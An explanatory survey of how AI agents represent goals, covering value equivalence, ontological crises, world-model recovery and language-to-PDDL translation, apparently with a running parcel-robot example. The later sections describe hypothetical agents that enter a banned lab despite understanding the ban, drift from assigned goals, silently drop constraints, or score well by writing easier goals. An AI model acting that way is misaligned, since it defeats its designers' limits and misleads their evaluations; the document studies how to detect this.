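Delia Graff Fara (2013), in *Specifying Desires*, questions whether a report of a desire has to give its full content. It can be true that Fiona wants to catch a fish even though a poisoned minnow would not satisfy her, because she wants a fish that is big enough for a meal and safe to eat. Likewise, "the designer wants the parcel in the office" can be true even if a delivery through the lab would not satisfy her. On this view, we cannot tell from a true report exactly what would satisfy the desire. We also need a rule for how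 much a report may leave out, because if a report is true whenever some desire entails it, then Nicholas wants a trip on the Concorde after all.

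## Goals when the world model is simplified or replaced

The goal "never enter the lab" can guide a robot only if the robot's world model contains a lab. Every usable model leaves out most of the world, and agents revise their models as they learn. Some changes to a model don't alter how a goal affects behaviour, but others remove what the goal refers to.

Abel and Ho give an example of a harmless simplification. Someone who knows every bike path in a town is driving to a new address. She can leave the bike paths out of her model because cars cannot use them, so the smaller model ranks her routes exactly as the full one does.

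### Models that give the same values

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define when an inaccurate model is as good for planning as the true one. Many planning programs work by repeatedly updating a function v that gives each state a number. For a policy π, the updated number for state s is

T<sub>π</sub>v(s) = the average of r(s, a) + γv(s′),

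where a is the action that π takes in s, and the model supplies the reward r and the next state s′. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and a given set of functions, if they produce the same updates for every policy and function in those sets.

With a lab penalty of 1 and γ = 0.9, the parcel robot's best achievable values are 0.81 at the dock, 0.9 in the hall, and 1 both on the stairs and in the lab. Suppose its floor plan wrongly shows the far door of the hall opening into the lab, with no penalty for going that way. The door leads to the stairs in the true model and to the lab in the wrong one, but both places have value 1, so both models update the hall to 0.9 × 1. For this v, the two models agree on every update under every policy, so the robot plans the right route even though its floor plan is wrong.

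The two models no longer agree if we add another function, such as the values of a policy that stays on the stairs forever but goes from the lab to the office. The stairs are then worth 0 and the lab 1, so the hall's updated value is 0 under the true model and 0.9 under the wrong one. Adding policies or functions can only shrink the set of equivalent models, and if we include all policies and functions, only the true model remains. In a building with five rooms and five actions, five linearly independent functions are enough to determine all 125 transition probabilities, provided that the policies cover every action in every room.

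This matters most when an agent cannot store an accurate model. Grimm and colleagues limited the capacity of their models and trained some to predict the next state and others to produce the right updates. In a grid with four rooms and a simple game called catch, the models trained on updates led to better policies at every capacity, especially the smallest.

*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) uses a looser definition, in which a model only has to give each policy the same value as the environment does. Several models usually meet this definition, even if it has to hold for every policy. If the robot's state records whether the hall light is on, and the light has no effect on deliveries, a model in which the light flickers at random still gives every policy its correct value. The best policy in any such model is also best in the real environment. Grimm and colleagues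 also show that, under mild assumptions, training the game-playing program MuZero reduces an upper bound on its model's error under this definition.

Whether a model contains enough information depends on its use, and the same is true of goal encodings. If the designer adds a penalty for crossing the hall in the dark, the flickering model no longer gives the right values, and the robot has to learn how the light really behaves.

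### How people simplify a maze

People also seem to plan with reduced models, and they may accept a slightly worse plan in return for having less to think about. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, call such a model a construal. In their account, a construal c is a set of cause-and-effect relationships that the person takes into consideration, and its value is

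VOR(c) = U(π<sub>c</sub>) − C(c).

Here π<sub>c</sub> is the plan that would be best if the relationships in c were the only ones, U(π<sub>c</sub>) is how well that plan does in the real task, and C(c) is the number of relationships in c. Suppose a maze has a wall across the direct path and a block in a far corner. Each step lowers U by 1, and going round the wall takes 12 steps.

| Obstacles considered | What happens | U | C | VOR |
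|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Walks into the wall and stays there | Very low | 0 | Very low |
| Block | Walks into the wall and stays there | Very low | 1 | Very low |
| Wall | Goes round in 12 steps | −12 | 1 | −13 |
| Wall and block | Goes round in 12 steps | −12 | 2 | −14 |

The best construal contains only the wall. Ho and colleagues assume that people choose a construal c with probability proportional to exp(VOR(c)/0.1). Their model's predicted awareness of an obstacle is the total probability of the construals that include it. In this example, that is almost 1 for the wall and almost 0 for the block.

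They tested the predictions on 825 people, who moved a dot through mazes on an 11-by-11 grid.

| Experiment | People | Task | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 161 | Twelve mazes with seven obstacles each, always visible | Rated awareness of each obstacle |
| Planning up front | 162 | Obstacles vanish after the first move | Rated awareness |
| Critical mazes | 156 | Four mazes in which some obstacles far from the best path affect which path is best | Rated awareness for half the people; recall and confidence for the rest |
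| Mouse, initial mazes | 167 | Obstacles appear only under the mouse pointer | Which obstacles people uncovered, and for how long |
| Mouse, critical mazes | 179 | The same | The same |

The model predicted every measure. That alone would be weak evidence, because people may remember an obstacle just because it caught their eye or they walked past it. Ho and colleagues ran two kinds of control. Some people looked at the same patterns for as long as the planners had, while waiting for a red dot to appear. Others followed a trail of crumbs along a planner's path, so they made the same moves without planning. The model still helped predict the planners' answers after Ho and colleagues accounted for both groups' answers.

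The analysis also included ten rival predictors, including an obstacle's distance from the path and how often a standard search program would run into it. Leaving out the version of the construal model in which people revise their construal as they plan always worsened the fit by the largest or second-largest amount. In the initial experiment, however, distance from the path travelled mattered about twice as much. The critical mazes are better evidence because their important obstacles could be far from the path and the construal model was the strongest predictor there.

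Ho and colleagues' results concern which obstacles people consider, and the researchers leave open how people find good construals. With seven obstacles there are 128 possible construals, and their program planned with each one and tried the plan in the full maze. A person who did this would work much harder than one who planned once with all seven obstacles. The researchers say that the procedure is not meant to describe human thinking.

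Simplified models also make it harder to infer goals from behaviour. A driver who passes close to a parked van may not mind the risk, or she may have left the van out of her construal. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) includes construals in the inference, so an observer can allow for what a person failed to consider.

### When the old states disappear

A construal of a maze leaves out obstacles but keeps the same positions and destination, so the goal still refers to something. A more thorough revision can replace the states themselves. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) imagines an agent that has learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which its designers defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model that contains no clearly defined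 atoms, it can no longer work out which states satisfy the goal. An ontology here is the set of states and objects in an agent's model, and an ontological crisis occurs when a goal defined on one ontology has no definite meaning in its replacement.

Designers could avoid the crisis by defining the goal on the agent's sensor readings, which remain the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this because designers care about the world, and the readings are a proxy that the agent may manipulate. For example, a robot meant to stay out of a lab might be given the goal of never seeing the lab's red floor. It could switch off its camera and go in.

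He proposes translating the goal instead. Let O₀ be the old set of states, O₁ the new one and U a utility function on O₀. A mapping φ from O₁ to O₀ gives each new state a probability distribution over old states, and the new state's utility is the average of U under that distribution. To choose φ, he also introduces a mapping in the other direction, φ⁻¹, which need not be a true inverse, and looks for the pair that minimises

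Σ<sub>x</sub> [D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹)] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

T₀ˣ and T₁ˣ contain each model's predictions about what action x does, and A₀ and A₁ contain its predictions about what the agent will sense. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one probability distribution approximates another, added up over all states. The first term translates a new state into the old model, predicts the effect of x there, translates the prediction back and compares it with the new model's own. (The formula as he prints it has an extra mapping in each sensor term, which makes the matrix sizes incompatible, but his text describes the version given here.)

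In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four cells. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. The table shows the best mapping his program found and its effect on two goals, each worth 1 if achieved. His agent's goal is to stand at the right end; the other goal is added for comparison.

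| New cell | Corresponding old cell | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was the third cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The translation agrees with common sense for the right end, but the third cell is harder. In the old corridor, "two steps from the left end" and "one step from the right end" were the same cell, so the two descriptions had the same formal meaning. In the new corridor they are different cells, and the method selects the one next to the right end. It would do this even if the designer had counted from the left, because the choice of φ depends only on the structure of the two models, not on the goal or the reason for it.

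Other parts of the method are arbitrary too. It weights all states equally, even those the agent rarely visits, and another measure of divergence could favour a different mapping. De Blanc's search got stuck in several different local optima, and he reports the best result of ten runs. He calls the method ad hoc and impractical for large models, and offers it as a starting point for work on the subject.

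### One lab becomes two rooms

Suppose the parcel robot discovers that a partition divides the lab into a clean room and a store, each with its own doors to the dock and the office. Going through either room takes two moves, and the hall route still takes three. The robot can easily find a mapping because it knows that both rooms are parts of what it used to call the lab. If both rooms inherit the lab's penalty, it will avoid both. But the designer didn't have the partition in mind when she wrote "never enter the lab", and she may have meant any of several things.

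| Reading of "never enter the lab" | Forbidden | Shortest permitted route |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out of the whole area | Both rooms | Hall |
| Do not contaminate the experiments | Clean room | Store |
| Keep away from the stored chemicals | Store | Clean room |
| Do not carry dirt from the store into the clean room | Going from the store to the clean room | Either room |

In the old model, the first three readings all excluded the same routes, so nothing the robot did could have revealed which one she meant. It could not express the fourth, because that reading concerns a move between rooms that the old model did not distinguish.

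The robot could settle the matter by learning her reason for the ban, most simply by asking her. If she is unavailable, it can look for evidence, such as a warning sign on the store, or weigh the readings by how likely they are. Let p be the probability that she would object to the store, with the usual penalty of 1 and γ = 0.9. The expected penalty for going through the store is then p, so the earlier thresholds for the lab penalty apply to p. The robot should use the store only if p is below 0.09, or below 0.9 if somebody blocks the stairs. While the stairs are open, it can avoid the store by taking the hall route, which is acceptable on every reading and only one move longer. A designer who thinks the 0.9 threshold is too risky would want the robot to give more weight to the chance of getting an answer while it waits.

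### Wanting something that nobody observes

Suppose the designer's reason was to keep the clean room sterile. She cannot observe sterility directly. It is a latent variable in her model of the world that explains what she does observe. The robot's model might contain particle counts and air flows but nothing that corresponds to "sterile". Several thresholds on the particle count could match her judgement in every case she has met but not in the next one.

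The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth made this argument about human values in general in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). People want their friends to be happy, not just to look happy, and happiness is a variable in their own model of other people. To act on this value, an AI system has to find what the variable corresponds to in its own model, which may divide the world differently. Sometimes nothing corresponds to it. For example, if a person wants to please the spirit of a dead ancestor, her goal is clear in her own model but refers to nothing in a model without spirits.

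The robot could learn the correspondence from examples, but it might learn which rooms the designer would call sterile instead of which rooms are sterile, because the labels record her judgements. If she labels a hundred rooms as sterile or not, a program can search its model for whatever fits her labels. "A room she would call sterile" fits them at least as well as "a sterile room", and fits better wherever she was mistaken. More labels of the same kind do not distinguish the two, although labels from cases where she had better instruments might.

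De Blanc had already pointed out that people also go through ontological crises and suggested studying how they reinterpret their values. People rarely abandon a goal when they learn that its terms were confused. Someone who learns that a solid table is mostly empty space still wants a solid table, presumably because her purpose for it has not changed. It is less clear what people do, or should do, when the purpose depended on the mistaken belief.

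### What success at many goals requires

If goals depend on a world model, we might hope to find out what model an agent has. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that we can recover an accurate model of an agent's environment from its behaviour if the agent is good enough at achieving a wide range of goals.

In this framework, goals are formulas in temporal logic. A simple goal is to reach one of a set of states, or take one of a set of actions, now, at the next step or eventually. A sequential goal is a list of simple goals to achieve in order, and its *depth* is the length of the list. A composite goal joins sequential goals with "or". For example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine, step by step, or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The agent receives a goal and the history so far, and returns an action. It has a failure rate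 of at most δ up to depth n if, for every composite goal whose sequential goals all have depth n or less, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

Let P be the true probability that an action a takes the agent from state s to state s′. The theorem is that the policy determines an estimate of P whose error is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose the parcel robot's door to the stairs opens four times out of five. We give the robot the goal of trying the door ten times and having it open either at most r times or more than r times. The robot must commit to one alternative, and its action shows which. A perfect agent picks "more than r" while that is more likely. With this door, it does so up to r = 7 and switches at r = 8. An observer who sees the switch can infer that the door opens with a probability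 between about 0.74 and 0.84. With a hundred attempts, a switch at r = 80 narrows the range to between 0.794 and 0.804. An imperfect agent may switch slightly too early or too late, which widens the range.

Depth matters because longer bets have more sub-goals. For the same door, with P = 0.8, the theorem guarantees that the error is no larger than the following values.

| Depth | No failures (δ = 0) | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
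|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.80 | No useful limit |
| 11 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| 101 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

An agent that often fails can therefore still reveal an accurate model, provided it keeps at least some fixed fraction of the best possible success rate on very deep goals. By contrast, Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that is perfect only at goals for the next step need not reveal anything about the probabilities. To have the best chance of reaching the stairs in one move, the robot only needs to know which action is most likely to get it there, not how often the door sticks.

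An agent can also be competent at these goals without knowing about rare events, such as a robot's one-in-a-thousand chance of rolling into the lab. If P is 0.001, even a perfect agent at depth 101 can have an error of up to 0.0045, more than four times P.

Real agents may do very well at some goals and fail at others of the same depth, which violates the theorem's assumption. Richens and colleagues tested this case in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals of every depth tested, but the average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. This is encouraging, though the environment was tiny and fully visible to the agent.

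The theorem is consistent with value equivalence. A robot whose only goal is to deliver parcels can do so perfectly with a false floor plan. Each new goal adds value functions that the model must get right, and if their range is wide enough, the model can contain little error. An agent can use a heavily simplified model only if its goals are few or similar.

The theorem does not specify how the agent represents its goals. The person running the test supplies each goal as a formula and observes only actions, so the agent could convert the formula into a reward function, an automaton or a vector, or have no internal representation that we would recognise as a goal. Richens and colleagues also point out that a policy can contain the information in a world model without the agent using a model to plan. The goals and the recovered model both use a list of states fixed in advance, so the method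 cannot reveal how the agent itself divides up the world. If the list has a single entry for the lab, the robot's answers will not show whether it distinguishes the clean room from the store.

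## Instructions to language-model agents

An agent built on a language model usually receives its goal as an ordinary sentence, such as "Bring the parcel to the office, but don't go through the lab". English can express goals that most formal languages cannot. A designer can tell a robot to come back by the other corridor, to stay out of the lab above all else, or to make sure it can always return to the dock. But no agreed rule turns every English sentence into a set of acceptable trips or a ranking of them. Linguists have written such rules for parts of English, but a grammar and a dictionary do not determine which office the designer means, or what she would want if somebody blocked the stairs.

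### What one sentence leaves open

Languages differ in what a speaker has to specify. Abel and Ho mention the Turkic languages, which require speakers to mark grammatically how they came to know a fact. Formal goal languages require other choices. A designer has to assign a number to entering the lab when writing a reward function, and a weight to a preference when writing it in PDDL3, but can leave all of this out when writing in English.

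| Question about the instruction | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Does the ban end when the robot delivers the parcel? | Yes (¬lab U office), or no (◇office ∧ □¬lab) |
| What does the ban cover? | The robot, the parcel, or both |
| What if somebody blocks the stairs? | Wait, use the lab, or ask |
| How long a detour is acceptable? | Any length, or up to some limit |
| What may the robot do to clear the stairs? | Nothing, ask for help, or move the obstacle itself |
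| Which parcel and which office? | The only ones nearby, or ones she mentioned earlier |

Some of these questions have an answer that the designer didn't state. Others may have no answer yet, because she never thought about the stairs. In that case the robot can't work out what she wanted from her sentence, however well it interprets it, and has to ask her or guess what she would decide.

The robot may have entered the lab because the instruction was ambiguous, because a program dropped the ban while translating a clear instruction, or because the robot understood the ban and went in anyway. Rewording the instruction would help only if the problem was ambiguity.

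### Comparing a translation with a reference

A designer can give her sentence a fixed meaning by having a language model translate it into PDDL and passing the result to a planner. The resulting plan is sure to achieve the translated goal, at least in the planner's model of the world. Whether it achieves what she asked for depends on the translation.

*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that tests whether a generated PDDL problem means the same as a reference problem. Earlier work had mostly checked whether a planner could solve the generated problem, which is a much weaker test. Here are four attempts at translating "bring the parcel to the office", leaving out the lab for now.

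| Generated goal | Valid PDDL? | Does a plan exist? | Same meaning as at(parcel, office)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| at(parcel, office with a missing bracket | No | No | No |
| at(parcel, dock) ∧ at(parcel, office) | Yes | No | No |
| at(parcel, lab) | Yes | Yes | No |
| at(parcel, office) ∧ at(robot, office) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The third goal passes both weaker tests, although it sends the parcel to the one room the designer wanted to avoid. A mistake in the initial state can also go unnoticed. If the model writes that the parcel starts in the office, the empty plan solves the problem. The fourth goal is correct but is written differently from the reference, so a program that compared the two files as text would reject it.

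Zuo and colleagues assume that both problems use the same actions. Two problems are then equivalent if we can rename the objects in one so that its initial state and its set of goal states become those of the other. Their program checks this in three steps:

1. It turns the initial state and the goal of each problem into graphs, with a node for every object, a node for every statement, and links from each statement to the objects it mentions.
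2. It completes each goal by adding every statement that is true in all the goal states that the agent can reach from the initial state.
3. It looks for a way to pair up the objects that makes the two graphs identical.

The second step lets the fourth goal pass. The only action in the parcel domain moves the robot and the parcel together, so in every reachable state where the parcel is in the office, the robot is there too. The program therefore adds at(robot, office) to the reference goal, which makes the two goals the same. If the robot could also move without the parcel, the goals would mean different things.

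Some instructions do not name particular objects. If the task is to build a tower of three blocks, any three will do. The program therefore compares the initial states and the goals separately, without requiring a block in the initial states to correspond to the same block in the goals.

The benchmark contains 145,918 pairs of descriptions and PDDL problems from three domains: the blocks world, a robot that carries balls between rooms, and robots that paint floor tiles. Some descriptions list every fact, while others are summaries, such as an instruction to turn each stack of blocks upside down. In 2024, GPT-4o wrote valid PDDL for 96.1% of the test problems and solvable PDDL for 94.4%, but only 24.8% of its translations were correct. Gemma 2 27B, the best of the models given extra training on the task, translated 34.2% correctly.

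Some of these low scores reflect files that did not fit the domain, which a model could produce even if it understood what the robot had to achieve. The blocks and ball-carrying domains did not divide objects into types, but the models kept adding types, probably because they had seen other versions of these domains that use them. Accuracy rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored this error.

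### How accurate translation has become

Newer models do far better on the same kind of problem. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) gave three models about 60 Planetarium problems and up to three attempts at each. After a failed attempt, the model received feedback and revised its file. The table shows how many translations had the same meaning as the reference, with and without a worked example in the prompt.

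| Model | No example, first attempt | No example, final | One example, first attempt | One example, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 18% | 27% | 40% | 42% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93% | 93% | 97% | 98% |
| Opus 4.7 | 97% | 100% | 98% | 100% |

The comparison with 2024 is inexact, because Rosa and colleagues used a small subset and allowed revisions. Zuo and colleagues also published their data, so the newer models may have been trained on some of it. Still, the two stronger models did nearly as well on their first attempt, so the improvement cannot come mainly from the feedback.

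Results for PDDL 2.1, which adds numbers and durations, are harder to interpret. Between 93% and 100% of the files from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 passed the checks that Rosa and colleagues ran without access to the reference, but only 7–25% of the files had the same structure as the reference. Many of the others may still have had the right meaning. On the Planetarium problems without an example, all of Opus 4.7's final translations were equivalent to the reference, although only 77% matched its structure.

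Some of the differences they found in PDDL 2.1 files do matter, such as a missing metric. If the parcel robot's goal is to minimise the number of moves plus a penalty of 5 for the lab, a translation without the metric has the same valid plans but doesn't rank them, so the planner can return the lab route without breaking any rule in the file.

When no reference exists, a person or program has to judge whether the translation is faithful. Rosa and colleagues used a language model as a critic, alongside a planner and other automatic checks. They inspected 24 outputs by hand and agreed with the critic on 13. The critic had accepted three unfaithful translations and rejected eight faithful ones. The sample was small, but it gives little reason to rely on such a critic alone.

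In *PDDLCoder*, Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues (2026) checked plans by running them, so they needed no reference. A language model wrote the actions and the problem in PDDL from a description, using a planner and other tools to find mistakes. The researchers then ran each plan in a separate simulation that the model could not access while writing. The plans worked for 89.6% of 106 problems, compared with at best 74.5% when language models wrote plans directly, without PDDL.

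One of the tools is a second language model that reads the description and the plan but not the PDDL. It can detect, for example, that the plan moves a ring that is underneath another ring. In this case the PDDL omitted a physical constraint that the description did not spell out. A planner cannot detect this because the plan is valid under the actions it received.

A plan can work even when the translation is wrong, and Laule and colleagues do not claim otherwise. Suppose a program leaves out the ban when it translates the parcel instruction. If the hall route happens to be the shortest, the robot takes it and passes the test, but it would go through the lab in a building where that route was shorter.

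Other recent work, such as *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026), still measures a translation's success mainly by whether a planner can solve it. A model trained only on this measure could score well by writing easier goals, such as "the parcel is at the dock" when the parcel is already there at the start.

Most of these tests also use descriptions much closer to PDDL than ordinary speech is. In *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026), a program generates every description from the PDDL file using fixed templates, so each fact in the file has a corresponding phrase in the text. A model can score well on such a test without working out what a careless speaker meant.

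Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, used more natural instructions. Employees at their company wrote 90 goals for video-game tests and standard planning domains, and more than half of the goals came from employees who had never used PDDL. Only 45 of the goals could be expressed with the available PDDL domain and objects. For the other 45, the right response was to explain that they could not be. Six models from 2025 responded correctly to 92–96% of the 90 goals.

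Each model nevertheless wrote a formula for two to four of the 45 inexpressible goals. The models made this mistake much more often with an early version of the prompt, before Balyo and colleagues added examples of why a goal might be inexpressible. The researchers counted every refusal of an inexpressible goal as correct without checking the explanation, so a model could get credit for refusing for the wrong reason.

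The parcel instruction belongs to this group if the goal must be a condition on the final state and the state does not record past visits to the lab. A translator that returns at(parcel, office) has dropped the part about the lab without saying so. Its output is valid PDDL, a planner can solve it, and it is true at the end of every trip the designer would accept. A translator that reports that it cannot express this part is more useful, because the designer can then choose a language with trajectory constraints.

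### An instruction as evidence

A translator produces one formula and discards the alternatives. A robot can instead keep several possible goals in mind and treat the instruction as evidence about which one the speaker has, much as inverse reward design does with a written reward function. The speaker's actions are evidence too. In simplified form, Bayes' rule gives

P(goal | actions, sentence) ∝ P(goal) × P(actions | goal) × P(sentence | goal).

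Suppose a large parcel and a small one are at the dock, and the designer says "Bring the parcel to the office". The sentence fits both equally well. But she has just wheeled a trolley to the dock, which she is four times as likely to do if she wants the large parcel moved than if she wants the small one moved. The probability that she means the large one is then 0.8. If she had said "the heavy parcel", and was nine times as likely to use those words for the large one, the trolley and the wording together would raise the probability to 0.97.

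*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying et al., 2024) presents an assistant called CLIPS. It assumes that the speaker has planned what she and the assistant should each do, and that her instruction briefly summarises part of this joint plan. For each possible goal, CLIPS works out plans that would achieve it and uses a language model to estimate how likely the speaker would be to summarise them in the words she used. It then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost across the goals that remain plausible.

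Zhi-Xuan and colleagues update the assistant's beliefs about the speaker's goal using her actions but not its own. Otherwise, an assistant that stood still while working out what she wanted might conclude that her goal required no help.

CLIPS was tested on 30 puzzles in which a person wants one of four coloured gems, often behind locked doors, and an assistant can fetch keys or open doors. The person makes some moves and then gives one instruction. In one puzzle she asks for a red key when there are three, and her movements show which one she needs. In another she asks for one red key but needs two to reach her gem, and CLIPS brings both.

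| Information or judge | Average probability given to the true goal |
|---|---|
| CLIPS, with actions and instruction | 0.74 |
| CLIPS with the instruction only | 0.55 |
| CLIPS with actions only | 0.31 |
| Human participants | 0.67 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 |

Guessing among four gems would give 0.25, so the actions alone were almost useless here, but they added a lot when combined with the instruction. The highest possible average was below 1 because in some puzzles the evidence fits several goals equally well. CLIPS's estimates had a correlation of 0.93 with the average ratings of the 100 human participants. GPT-4V dates from 2023, so its poor result doesn't show what current models can do.

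The comparison most relevant to instructions is with literal assistants, which used a language model to work out which commands the person's words could mean, without considering the person's goal. They chose the right key or door with 58–65% precision, compared with 97% for CLIPS, and the person's goal took about one and a half times as many steps to achieve.

CLIPS can also act sensibly when it remains unsure of a person's goal. In one puzzle, a person asks it to unlock a red door, but there are two red doors, and CLIPS opens the one that leads to both of the gems she might want. In a second set of tests, in a simulated home, a person lays out three plates and asks for "the forks and knives", and CLIPS has to infer that she wants three of each.

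CLIPS works through every possible goal one by one, which is feasible with four gems but not with everything a person might ask for. Its goals are also conditions on final states, so a ban on the lab would have to be expressed as a cost of certain moves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow for this in principle by letting the assistant be uncertain about costs as well as goals.

It also never asks a question, though they identify asking as the natural next step. Suppose the stairs are blocked, and the parcel robot thinks the designer's ban on using the lab is equally likely to be strict (a penalty of 5) or mild (a penalty of 0.5). With γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 for delivery, using the lab is worth −4.1 under a strict ban and 0.4 under a mild one, an average of −1.85. Waiting is worth 0. If the robot can ask and get an answer in one move, it will use the lab only if the ban is mild, so asking is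 worth 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.18. With these numbers, the robot should skip the question only if it is at least 99% sure that the ban is mild.

### When the agent understands the goal but does not follow it

Now suppose the designer has told the robot that the ban is absolute. The robot can restate the ban correctly and identify which routes break it, but it goes through the lab anyway. Neither a clearer instruction nor a more accurate translation would have prevented this.

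An agent's behaviour alone often does not reveal whether this has happened. Suppose a robot is allowed to enter only certain rooms, and a tester finds it in another. The description of the permitted rooms may have been vague, or the robot may have misread a clear description or disregarded one it understood.

Inability is another possible explanation. Laule and colleagues note that language models that plan directly often choose actions whose preconditions are false, or never reach the goal. A model that tries to move a ring from underneath another is probably pursuing the right goal badly. To separate lack of skill from lack of commitment, a tester can measure the skill on its own. Suppose the robot completes the hall route in 95 of 100 trials when told to take that route, but in only 70 of 100 when told to make a delivery that avoids the lab. Navigation errors would explain about five of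 the 30 failures. The robot may also have trouble choosing a route, which the tester can check by asking it to pick the permitted one from a list. If it does so reliably, the remaining failures suggest that it is not using its full ability to pursue the goal.

This gives a simple measure of *goal-directedness*: the share of its ability that an agent uses for its assigned goal. For the robot, it is 70/95, or about 74%. The measure depends on how well the tester has identified the necessary skills. If the tester forgets that the robot must also remember the ban for the whole trip, a memory failure will look like a lack of commitment.

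In a long task, the timing of failures matters as well as their number. Suppose two robots each break the ban on 8 of 100 deliveries. The first does so at a steady rate, while the second obeys for 60 deliveries and then breaks the ban 8 times in the last 40. Only the second shows *goal drift*, a gradual departure from the assigned goal. It may have lost access to the original instruction as its record of the task grew longer, or it may have begun to copy its own earlier shortcuts. The stairs may also have become busier. To find the cause, the tester can repeat the instruction before delivery 61, and can start a fresh robot under the later conditions. If the fresh robot breaks the ban just as often, the failures are due to the conditions rather than the length of the task.

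A written goal can also move away from its source as a program revises it. In one group of planning domains, Rosa and colleagues found that 67% of GPT-4.1-mini's first attempts had the same structure as the reference, but only 57% of its final versions did. Meanwhile, the share that passed the automatic checks and the critic rose from 40% to 42%. Some changes may have preserved the meaning, but revising a goal to satisfy an imperfect judge does not guarantee that it stays close to the original.

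Limits need a stricter standard than most goals because a single violation may do the damage. If a robot has an independent 2% risk of breaking the ban on each trip, it has a 64% chance of entering the lab at least once in 50 trips. An agent can therefore have a high average success rate and still be almost certain to break an absolute ban if it works for long enough.

Researchers might hope to learn what goal an agent is pursuing from its activations, the lists of numbers a language model computes as it processes text. They can train a small program, called a probe, to predict the goal from these numbers. If the probe is accurate on new cases, the activations contain information about the goal.

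But the agent may not be using that information. Because the instruction is part of the model's input, a probe could detect "don't go through the lab" even in a robot that is about to go in. A better test is to change the activations the probe relies on, so that they resemble those of a robot with no ban, and see whether the robot changes its route. If it does, and similar changes to unrelated activations don't have this effect, the researcher has evidence that the information guides behaviour.

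The training examples are a further difficulty. If they all come from a robot that does what it is told, the stated goal and the pursued goal are always the same, and the probe may learn to detect either one. The designer's labels for sterile rooms had a similar problem, because they fitted "rooms she would call sterile" as well as "sterile rooms". The researcher needs examples in which the two goals differ, such as those from robots trained to take the fastest route whatever their instructions. And a probe that distinguishes only between "lab allowed" and "lab banned" cannot show whether the robot represents the ban as ending at delivery or as still applying when somebody blocks the stairs.
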